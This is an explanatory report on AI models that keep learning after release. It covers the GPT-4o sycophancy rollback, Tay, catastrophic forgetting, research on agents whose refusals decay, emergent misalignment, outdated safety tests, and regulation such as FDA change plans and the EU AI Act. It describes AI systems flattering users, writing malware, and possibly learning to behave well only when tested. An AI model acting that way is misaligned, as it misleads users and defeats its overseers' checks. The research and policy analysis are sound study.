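The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. People in the trial preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the new version praised users too much and went too far to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway. Its release process included no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The trial was a poor substitute for such a test because it measured much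 the same thing as the new reward signal. If people give flattery a thumbs-up during training, they will probably also prefer it in a trial.

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25, and they soon complained about its flattery. When one user asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

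The older version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have undone the model's recent gains in mathematics, science and programming.

It is hard to establish how much harm the flattery did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, including a teenager in California who had discussed suicide with the chatbot since March. The cases involve several versions of ChatGPT over several months, and the April update was in use for only about four days, so it cannot account for most of them. They also don't amount to a single incident that passes the threshold for large harm. But reporters can find only some of the cases, and a chatbot can worsen a person's delusions in conversations that no one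 else sees.

GPT-4o was a frozen model at the time, so people received the version OpenAI had tested, but the tests had not measured the behaviour that turned out to matter.

### Tay

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from the public. Tay chatted with Americans aged 18 to 24 on Twitter and other services. Fortune (2016) reported that it was supposed to get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it recorded conversations to tailor its replies to each person.

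Within 24 hours of its release, Tay was posting offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) attributes the messages to a coordinated attack by some of Tay's users. Microsoft had built in filters, run studies with varied groups of users and tested Tay under many conditions, but had overlooked this form of abuse.

Tay shows that some users will deliberately try to corrupt a system that adapts to them, and will start on the first day. People often cite it as proof that a machine that learns from the public will learn the worst from it, but the evidence is weaker than that because Microsoft did not describe the flaw that the attackers used. Some of the messages may have come from things Tay had learned, and others from users who found a way to make it produce them.

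### How new training erases old abilities

Deliberate abuse is only one obstacle to letting a model learn from its users. When a neural network learns something new, even something harmless, it tends to overwrite what it already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview from early 2026, notes that researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and that it still occurs in large language models.

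An imaginary model with two weights can show how this happens. The model gives each request a score and refuses if the score is above 0.5:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Here *x*₁ is 1 if the request concerns computer security, and *x*₂ is 1 if it asks for a working attack. Otherwise they are 0. After safety training, *w*₁ is 0.7 and *w*₂ is 0.3. A request for an attack scores 1.0, so the model refuses it. But a student's harmless question about security scores 0.7, so the model refuses that too.

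Users complain, and the developer trains the model on harmless questions alone, with a target score of 0. The error for such a question is *w*₁², and its slope is 2*w*₁. If the step size is 0.25, each update cuts *w*₁ in half:

*w*₁(new) = *w*₁ − 0.25 × 2*w*₁ = 0.5*w*₁

The other weight never changes, because *x*₂ is 0 in every new example.

| Updates | *w*₁ | Score of a harmless question | Score of a request for an attack |
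|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 (refuses) | 1.00 (refuses) |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 (answers) | 0.65 (refuses) |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.175 (answers) | 0.475 (answers) |

After two updates the model helps with attacks, although the developer showed it only harmless questions and each update improved its answers to them. Both kinds of request depend on *w*₁, and the new examples don't measure how changing it affects the model's old ability to refuse attacks. With *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1, the model would answer every harmless question and refuse every request for an attack. Training would reach these values if the developer mixed some of the old examples in with the new ones.

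Real models have billions of weights, but the same thing can happen when a skill and a safety habit share some of them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a plausible case in which a programming assistant refuses some requests and users object, most of them truthfully, that they are security professionals. If the assistant's weights change in whatever direction satisfies users, it gradually learns to give in when someone objects, even if that person is an attacker.

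Mixing in old examples is a common defence against forgetting, but developers must keep the old material and pay to train on it again. Another is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but would not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

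### Nested Learning

Google researchers have proposed a more ambitious approach, in which different parts of a network learn at different speeds. A language model's input changes with every word, while its long-term knowledge does not change at all during use. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a test model, Hope, with blocks of weights that update at different intervals between these extremes. One block might update every 512 tokens and another every 2,048. The fast blocks learn new material while the slow ones preserve what the model already knows.

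The full *Nested Learning* paper (2025) tests this with Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that few people speak. A model studies material on one language, then the other, and then translates phrases from both into English. An ordinary model using in-context learning translated each language adequately when it learned them separately, but did much worse when it learned them one after the other. Hope, with three additional levels of memory, learned them one after the other and almost matched the ordinary model's results from learning them separately.

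The researchers trained versions of Hope from scratch with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. They also rebuilt parts of two existing models, the larger with 8 billion weights, and trained them further on 15 billion tokens. Transformer cites an estimate of about a trillion weights for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which would make it about 125 times as large as the biggest model in these tests. Results at this scale don't show whether the method would preserve a large model's habits through months of use.

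*Nested Learning* states that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity has to discard something to make room. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method is "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He also pointed out that people still choose and prepare the material it learns from. A system that learned as a person does would have to find its own lessons in its experience and work out which were worth keeping.

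### Agents that became less safe as they improved

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how agents' safety changes when they improve themselves. They looked for unwanted changes, which they call "misevolution", in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

To test changes in weights, the researchers used models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving programming problems. All of these models became less safe, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful, much as in the example with two weights. When the researchers repeated this training for 200 steps and checked two models every 10 steps, safety declined gradually. In a separate test, an agent that had learned to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided links to fraudulent websites. Extra safety training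 afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original level.

The memory experiment kept the model's weights fixed. An agent running on a large coding model worked through a set of real software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without these notes in its input. In another experiment, software searched for the workflow that solved the most programming problems, and the researchers tested the agent before and after the search.

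| What changed | Harmful requests refused before | Refused after | Refused after an attempted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from earlier work | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The repairs were two short instructions, one telling the agent to treat its notes as references and decide independently, and the other telling it to pay attention to safety. The drop in refusals somewhat overstates the loss of safety, because an agent that tries to write harmful code may fail. With its notes, the first agent's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, while the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

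The improved workflow, which looked harmless, had the model write three solutions and pick the best. When the request was for malware, the best solution tended to be the most complete one. In one case the agent rejected a version that only printed a message and chose one that contacted an attacker's server.

Memory could also change an agent suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every 10. It stayed safe until round 60 and then became much less safe. Some time after round 50, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred the rule that refunds earn good ratings. Each test used only 10 questions, so the figures are rough, but the logs support this explanation.

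The tool experiments are weaker evidence about learning because they measure poor judgement about a new tool, not a change in a previously safe agent. Agents often failed to notice malicious code in software they had found online. The best of six refused it only 7% of the time, though telling that agent to check for dangers raised its refusals to 69%.

These were all laboratory tests on models from 2025 or earlier, some with invented histories, so they don't show how often deployed agents go wrong this way. The memory result still matters for today's products because it required no continual learning. A frozen model that had refused almost every harmful request accepted nearly half of them once its input included notes on ordinary programming work.

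### Emergent misalignment

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, training mostly weakened good behavior. Training can also cause bad behavior on subjects it didn't cover. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on other subjects also produced it. They made sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other fields, trained a copy of GPT-4o on each set, and asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained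 on correct answers to the same questions did not change in this way.

A later study, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), measured how large such a change can be. The researchers trained an open model with 7 billion weights on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. They collected ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another model rate them from 0 to 9. Answers rated below 3, which they counted as misaligned, were very rare before the training and made up about 45% afterwards.

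Training on a random 5% of the advice, about 295 examples, was enough to produce roughly the same rate. Leaving out the most influential 20% of examples lowered the rate to about 40%, while leaving out the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. An automatic safety filter flagged all the advice as harmful but was worse at identifying the examples that did the most damage.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a tool that separates the model's internal activity into millions of patterns. They found one that is strongest when the model processes the words of morally dubious characters. When they strengthened this pattern in the original GPT-4o, it gave malicious answers. When they suppressed it in the badly trained copies, those answers became less common. They suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from the text it is trained on, and that training on bad advice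 strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits.

The change was easy to reverse, which makes it less alarming for systems that learn from the public. When a model had learned from insecure code, training it on about 120 examples of secure code brought its misaligned answers back down to 0.1%, and correct health advice worked almost as well. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

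Mixing ordinary material into the training data also seems to help. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on data that was half harmful advice and half ordinary conversation. Five showed negligible emergent misalignment and one showed 18%. Mixing helped less when Wang and colleagues combined right and wrong answers on the same subject, where 25% wrong health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment. The two studies used different models as well as different mixtures, so it isn't clear which explains the gap in results.

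LoRA adds extra weights to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged, but this does not by itself prevent bad behavior. Paulo and colleagues used LoRA, and their model behaved badly while the extra weights were in use, although removing them would have restored the original model.

### Is continual learning the main missing ability?

Despite these risks, there is reason to let models learn during use. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that the lack of continual learning is a huge bottleneck. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them 5 out of 10 at these tasks. The lack of improvement bothered him more than the low score. After enough corrections, a model would learn his style well enough to suggest good paragraphs, but it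 lost what it had learned when the session ended.

In August 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compared models that learn by writing notes to a series of students who have never played the saxophone. Each student reads the notes left by earlier students, tries the instrument for the first time and adds more notes for the next. No matter how many students contribute, the notes will never let a beginner play well at the first attempt. Patel thinks the same is true of many skills that people learn at work, so models that can only write notes between sessions will not be able to do whole jobs as well as people.

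The analogy is persuasive for playing an instrument but less so for office work. At most of what an employer asks of it, a language model is more like an experienced musician playing an unfamiliar piece than a beginner. A colleague's comments in the margin can be very useful to such a musician.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar argument on his blog Interconnects. He thought AI developers could get the effects of continual learning without copying how people learn, just as people build aeroplanes without copying birds. Developers would need to give models much more information about a user's work and better software for finding the relevant parts. All of Lambert's posts on Interconnects came to an estimated 500,000 tokens, which some models could already take as input, but he had never tried supplying them. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*,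 another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, likewise suggested solving Patel's editing problem by collecting good examples of the style and putting them in the input at the start.

Lambert's solution is limited by how much text a model can take in. Transformer reports that an older Google model could take in about 2 million tokens, or 25 novels. An agent that read and wrote half a million tokens a day would fill that in four days. After that, software has to summarise the agent's history or select parts of it, and a summary can preserve a decision but lose the reason for it. Patel complains that a programming agent will sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with its user, because the software dropped the explanation when it shortened the agent's history.

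The results on ARC-AGI-3 support both of them. Frozen models learned unfamiliar games better than most people, as Lambert would expect. But GPT-6 Astra did much worse when it kept only its notes, so the notes left out much of what it had learned. Lambert also concedes that remembering more may not be enough for the hardest work, such as original research in biology, where models have to learn new skills.

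In December 2025, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level continual learning might take 5 to 10 years, although companies would probably release partial versions in 2026. In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, citing its rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason. For both forecasts to be right, continual learning would have to arrive at the early end of that range, or models would have to match experts without it. Progress in mathematics can't show which would happen, because a proof needs little of the knowledge that people build up over months in a particular workplace.

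Leading products still rely on the approach Lambert favours. Transformer's overview describes ChatGPT and Claude as frozen models with a separate store of notes about the user, and Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but in August Patel was still writing about it as a future development.

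### When a safety test expires

If continual learning arrives, it will create a new problem for testing models. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that students of machine learning are taught never to mix training and testing, and that safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after release. Patel imagines a model that updates every day from millions of work sessions, in which case a test done before release would describe a version no longer in use.

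Slow changes are the hardest to catch. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests when it is released, and each week's learning removes 1% of the refusals that remain. After 26 weeks it refuses:

0.99 × 0.99²⁶ ≈ 76%

A weekly test with 100 new requests would find about one fewer refusal each time, and chance alone can easily change the count by three. If the testers only compared each version with the one before, they might approve all 26 versions. To detect the decline, they would have to compare each version with the original. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a similar rule that would limit how far a model may move from the version that passed its tests and require new tests when it reaches the limit.

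Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections in place of a single test before release. These would probably catch a gradual decline like the one in Shao and colleagues' self-trained models, but a customer service agent that changed its behaviour after one refund could do a lot of damage before the next inspection. If the model also learns from the test questions, more frequent tests may teach it to recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

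Testers could instead look inside the model after each update to check whether the mechanisms behind its safe behaviour are still there. Wang and colleagues' results give some reason for hope. The pattern they linked to malicious characters became stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers in their tests. But they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and they compared a model before and after a short period of training. According to the Oxford post, nobody yet has mature methods for tracking such mechanisms while a model keeps changing.

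Defenders of continual learning can reply that frozen systems also become unsafe, because the world around them changes. A frozen model may keep recommending software after someone finds a serious flaw in it. People also change how they use a product. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that many users had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier, and that its tests had not kept up.

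Even a test of a frozen model's abilities can go out of date. Better software around unchanged weights greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 and helped a fairly small model run the adaptive worm. If a government had tested these models with the older software and found them harmless, its verdict would have been wrong within months.

So developers need to repeat safety tests whether or not a model's weights change. Freezing the weights makes the results easier to interpret. If a frozen model fails a test it used to pass, the cause is in its input, its tools or the test itself, and testers can check by rerunning the old test on identical weights. With a model that learns from its users, they would also have to search through everything it had learned since the last test.

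## Regulating by adaptation, autonomy and generality

Regulators can control how software that learns changes after release, or restrict which properties a single system may combine. Medical regulators already control changes, because doctors must be able to trust each new version of a program that reads scans. Most restrictions on combining properties are still proposals.

### A medical device with permission to change

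In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a medical device with a significant change. A December 2022 law lets manufacturers instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and later changes that follow the plan need no new application.

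The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that manufacturers submit a list of specific changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol must set the pass marks before the manufacturer knows the test results. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

Fibresolve, a program from the Californian company Imvaria, analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It outputs only "suggestive" or "inconclusive", and specialists make the diagnosis.

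Imvaria tested the first version on 300 patients, of whom 137 had scans detailed enough for the program's approved use. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the program flagged 55% of the patients in this group who had the disease, while a panel of experts working without biopsies identified 20%. But it wrongly flagged 18% of those with other lung diseases, compared with the panel's 5%. The FDA objected that the way Imvaria had chosen its targets made the program look better, and concluded that it offered "a small probable benefit". It authorised the program in 2024 but required a further study with modern scans, because the test scans dated from 2005 to 2018.

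In November 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a plan that lets Imvaria change the model's design, train it on new data and add inputs besides the scan. If Imvaria departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it is legally required to apply again before selling the changed program.

Imvaria then developed a second version that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, it reverts to the first version. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, ran both versions on the original 300 patients. One of the researchers is Imvaria's chief executive.

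| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease flagged, all scans | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients correctly not flagged, all scans | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| Patients with the disease flagged, detailed scans | 22 of 40 (55.0%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| Other patients correctly not flagged, detailed scans | 80 of 97 (82.5%) | 82 of 97 (84.5%) |

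These gains are small enough to be due to chance, but the plan required only good evidence that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse. Across all scans, the program flagged 3.6 percentage points more of the patients who had the disease, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The update passed because even a loss of 1.2 points is well within the 10-point limit.

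A 10-point margin would be risky on its own. With the same uncertainty, an update that appeared to lose 5 points could still pass, because the low end of its range would be about −9.8 points. If Imvaria compared each version only with the one before, two such updates could lower the share from 41% to 31%.

The plan guards against this with a fixed standard. Every version must also be shown to flag more than 30% of patients with the disease, as the original was. At the usual level of statistical confidence, a version must flag about 33 of the 83 to meet that standard, only one fewer than version 1 did.

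A weakness of the plan is that Imvaria can reuse the same 300 patients for testing. A company that tries many designs on the same patients may end up choosing one that suits them by luck. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is not a new independent test. They rightly argue that it is far more efficient than a new clinical study for every revision, but modern scans would be needed to show how well either version works today.

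### New abilities and automatic updates

A change control plan can let a program improve at its job without letting it take on another. The FDA guidance describes hypothetical software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer cannot advertise or sell it for that purpose without a new application, because the plan did not include a test of predictions. Similarly, software approved to find misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays would need a new application before it could also look for collapsed lungs.

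This keeps the device's range of tasks nearly fixed while its weights change. It works because someone can write down what the device is for and test it on patients whose diagnosis is known. A general agent has no comparable list of tasks, so its developer would find it much harder to predict which changes matter.

The guidance allows plans in which software updates itself automatically, including different updates at different hospitals, but recommends clear limits on how far such updates can go. *AEGIS*, which proposes a way to supervise adaptive medical AI, reports that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation, so most devices do not learn while in use. It also reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026. Change control plans are still uncommon too. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food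 and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices authorised in 2024, or about 17%.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to change but applies it to many kinds of software. It defines an AI system partly by its autonomy and says that such a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a frozen model is still an AI system under the Act.

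The strictest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. If such a system keeps learning after its release, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect its later inputs. For example, a hiring program might reject applicants from a certain college and then learn only from the careers of people the company hired. Its data would contain no evidence that the rejected applicants could have done well. The provider would have to look for and correct this feedback loop.

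Social media feeds contain the best-known feedback loop of this kind, but the Act does not list ordinary feeds as high-risk. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommender systems.

The AI Act also requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. Changes to a learning system are exempt if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. Like the FDA's plans, this exception requires the provider to foresee how the system will change.

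Most of these duties do not apply yet. A law amending the Act took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley, a law firm. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates for high-risk systems and for labelling. The duties for developers of general-purpose models began earlier. They include documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk assessment.

| Duties | Apply from |
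|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content | December 2, 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

In December 2026, therefore, the provider of a hiring program that learns from its own decisions does not yet have to meet the Act's rule on feedback loops. The exception for planned changes also has little practical effect, because the assessment it refers to checks compliance with duties that do not yet apply. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply.

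Under Europe's existing rules on medical devices, an update to medical software may count as a significant change and require a new assessment. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) report in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the resulting cost often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. A proposed reform would add change control plans to these rules, but legislators had not adopted it as of August 2026.

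Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome the plans but consider them inadequate for the most adaptive software. A manufacturer can plan to retrain a model on more scans, but can't plan for whatever a model might learn from years of new patients. They also describe an agent that consults a medical database. Its answers can change whenever someone adds an article, even if its developer never updates its weights. A rule that counts only new versions of the model as changes would miss this adaptation.

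### Setting limits on the weights in advance

Computer scientists have begun to look for ways to guarantee that an update is safe without predicting what it will contain. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a range of weights within which a model is certain to keep meeting a chosen standard on known examples. Training can then move the weights anywhere inside that range. If an update would take them outside it, the method moves them to the nearest allowed values.

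The imaginary model with two weights stopped refusing requests for attacks after training on harmless questions. It gave a harmless question a score of *w*₁ and a request for an attack a score of *w*₁ + *w*₂, and it refused anything that scored above 0.5.

Suppose the developer first works out that the model will keep refusing requests for attacks as long as *w*₁ is at least 0.25 and *w*₂ at least 0.3, because such a request then always scores at least 0.55. The same training would now stop at *w*₁ = 0.25. A harmless question would score 0.25 and get an answer, while a request for an attack would score 0.55 and get a refusal. The guarantee holds for any training examples, including those from someone trying to corrupt the model.

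Finding the largest safe range exactly is too hard for real networks, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use simple shapes such as boxes, which leave out some safe values. They tested the method on small image collections, hate-speech detection and adapting a model to several languages. These tasks are far simpler than controlling an agent with billions of weights and internet access. The guarantee also covers only the behaviour the developer specifies. OpenAI could not have used the method to prevent flattery in GPT-4o without first deciding to measure flattery.

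### Aguirre's proposal to limit combinations

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, wants to prevent certain systems from being built. In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at difficult mental tasks). Such a system could replace people instead of helping them, and people might be unable to control it.

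Aguirre would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of the properties. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be extremely capable without being general or acting on its own. A driverless car needs autonomy and skill but only has to drive. He proposes rules that become stricter as a system combines more of the properties:

| The system is strong in | Before training | Before release |
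|---|---|---|
| None of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| One | No requirements | Depends on its risks and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case with stronger guarantees, including a way to shut the system down |

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of major harm is below a set level. Aguirre would also hold developers liable for harm from systems that are strong in all three, even if the developers had not been negligent. He would ban any model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations or running at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, until countries agreed to raise the limits.

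Learning is not one of the three properties. Under this scheme, a social media feed that learns every day is less worrying than a general agent with frozen weights. This ranking fits what agents can already do by learning from their input, but the scheme leaves out the problem that safety tests become outdated as a model's weights change. A system could also gain one of the three properties after its release, so a regulator would have to classify it more than once.

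The limits on computing are much easier to check than autonomy or generality, because very large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. But they are high compared with Carlsmith's and Cotra's estimates for the brain. At Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the limit on running speed would allow a system with the computing power of 100,000 brains:

10²⁰ / 10¹⁵ = 100,000

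The training limit equals Cotra's middle estimate, and a program that learned as efficiently as a person would use a thousandth of it. The caps could slow companies that improve their models mainly by making them larger, but they would not stop someone who found a much more efficient method. They also would not affect the adaptive worm, whose language model runs on one GPU. Aguirre's rules for combinations would have to cover such cases, and those rules depend on judgements that people can dispute.

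Some agents may also have partly crossed the boundary. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were highly autonomous and skilled, but whether they were general enough to fall into Aguirre's strictest group depends on how generality is tested. This is a practical problem for regulators, because a developer facing a costly review could argue that its agent was just below the line on one of the three properties.

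### Bengio's Scientist AI

The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio proposes building AI that is intelligent and general but does not act to pursue goals in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions about them. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to work on it.

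The system would keep several theories in mind and weigh each one by how well it fits the evidence, with a preference for simpler theories. Its answer to a question would combine them all:

chance of harm = sum over all theories of (chance the theory is right × chance of harm if it is right)

One use would be to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose an agent wants to run a clean-up program on a company's server. There is a 90% chance that the program deletes only temporary files, in which case the chance of harm is 0.1%. There is a 10% chance that it also deletes backups, in which case the chance of harm is 60%:

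0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.061

The combined risk is about 6%. If the company blocks any action with a risk above 1%, the agent has to stop. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have put the risk at 0.1% and let the agent go ahead.

This is attractive because the checker needs no goals of its own and can reject an action without certainty about what will happen. But the estimate is only as good as the theories. If none of them includes the possibility that the program deletes backups, the calculation gives 0.1% again. Someone must also decide what counts as harm and set the threshold. A low threshold would block much ordinary work, while a high one would let many small risks add up.

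The 2025 paper sets out a research programme but does not show that a system as capable as the best agents can be built this way. The system could also become part of an agent if a user asked it which action is most likely to achieve some aim, had other software carry out that action, reported the result and asked again. Bengio's design would make the part that answers questions safer, but someone would still have to control what people connect it to.

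### Why tools tend to become agents

The idea of relying on tools is older than today's language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example of a "tool AI" because it calculates and displays a route but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. Gwern Branwen replied in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete such tools. The "want" in the title refers to economic and technical pressure, not to desires in the software.

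Part of the argument is that human review is slow. Suppose a task takes 200 steps. A tool needs two seconds to suggest each one, and a person needs a minute to check it. The task then takes about three and a half hours, while an agent that acts on its own suggestions finishes in less than seven minutes. If the agent's mistakes are cheap to fix, a business has a strong reason to remove the person. In fields such as high-speed trading, a person could not keep up at all.

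Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which experiment to run, which data to collect and which problem to spend more computing on, whereas a tool has to learn from whatever people give it. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, a player learns what a key does by deciding to press it. Someone who could only watch a recording of another player's moves might never see the most useful test.

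The market has since moved in the direction Branwen expected. Developers have connected chatbots to browsers and command lines, and customers pay for agents that can finish a job. Other people can also add such tools without the original developer. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "systems gain" for abilities a model acquires from added tools and software. Such software often costs little compared with training a model, and others can copy it freely once they know how it works. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops such models, and the rest at GovAI.

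This is a serious problem for Aguirre's proposal. A regulator might approve a model as a capable and general tool, and a customer might make it autonomous a week later with a few hundred lines of code. The law would then have to cover the customer's system as well as the model. Goemans and colleagues recommend extending the law in this way, including rules for what people may delegate to agents and for the cloud companies that run those agents. They expect tests of the model itself to remain useful but not sufficient.

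Branwen's argument establishes an incentive to make systems autonomous, but laws can oppose incentives, as speed limits oppose drivers' incentive to arrive sooner. In some fields, customers already accept tools that do not act. Fibresolve gives specialists one piece of information and leaves the diagnosis to them, because a wrong diagnosis can lead to harmful treatment. A ban on autonomy would be harder to maintain in office software, where delay is expensive and the harm from any single mistake is usually small. It would also need international support, since a company could otherwise buy agents from a country without the ban.

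### A drug-discovery model that proposed toxic molecules

Even if AI systems remained tools, people could use them to do harm. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins (2022), describes an experiment with a drug-discovery model. Urbina and Ekins's employer, a small American drug company, had built the model to suggest useful medicines. It normally penalised molecules that another program predicted would be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers made it favour such molecules instead.

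In less than six hours the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold for toxicity. Some were known chemical weapons, and many others were new. The researchers had not thought of their work as a security risk, and they warned that other companies might be overlooking the same possibility.

The software was narrow and did not act on its own. People chose its goal and could easily change it, much as Samuel could make his checkers program play to lose. Losing at checkers is harmless, but a list of toxic molecules could help someone with the means to make them. This is evidence against treating narrowness as a sign of safety.

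But the experiment did not show that the model could produce a weapon. The researchers did not make or test any of the new molecules. Their toxicity was predicted, and such predictions can be wrong, especially for molecules unlike those in the training data. The study did not test whether anyone could make the molecules, keep them stable or use them to hurt people. It also did not compare the model's help with what a trained chemist could find in existing publications. Since effective chemical weapons are already known, a longer list of candidates may not remove the main obstacle for an attacker.

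Transformer goes further and predicts that the first society-wide AI risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. The toxic-molecule study makes this more plausible, but it is weak evidence because the experiment produced only computer predictions.

Under Aguirre's scheme, even a system that is strong in only one property can face rules before its release, depending on its risks and use. Regulators would need to apply such rules often, though, because if they concentrated on systems with all three properties, they might pay too little attention to a small program with dangerous expertise. Controls on laboratories, materials and equipment can also reduce the danger without requiring anyone to decide how intelligent the software is.

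### Limiting power and access instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that debates about AI safety focus too much on capability. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. A simple system with access to critical machinery can do far more than a very capable one with no permissions. Society should therefore limit what AI systems can affect, however capable they become.

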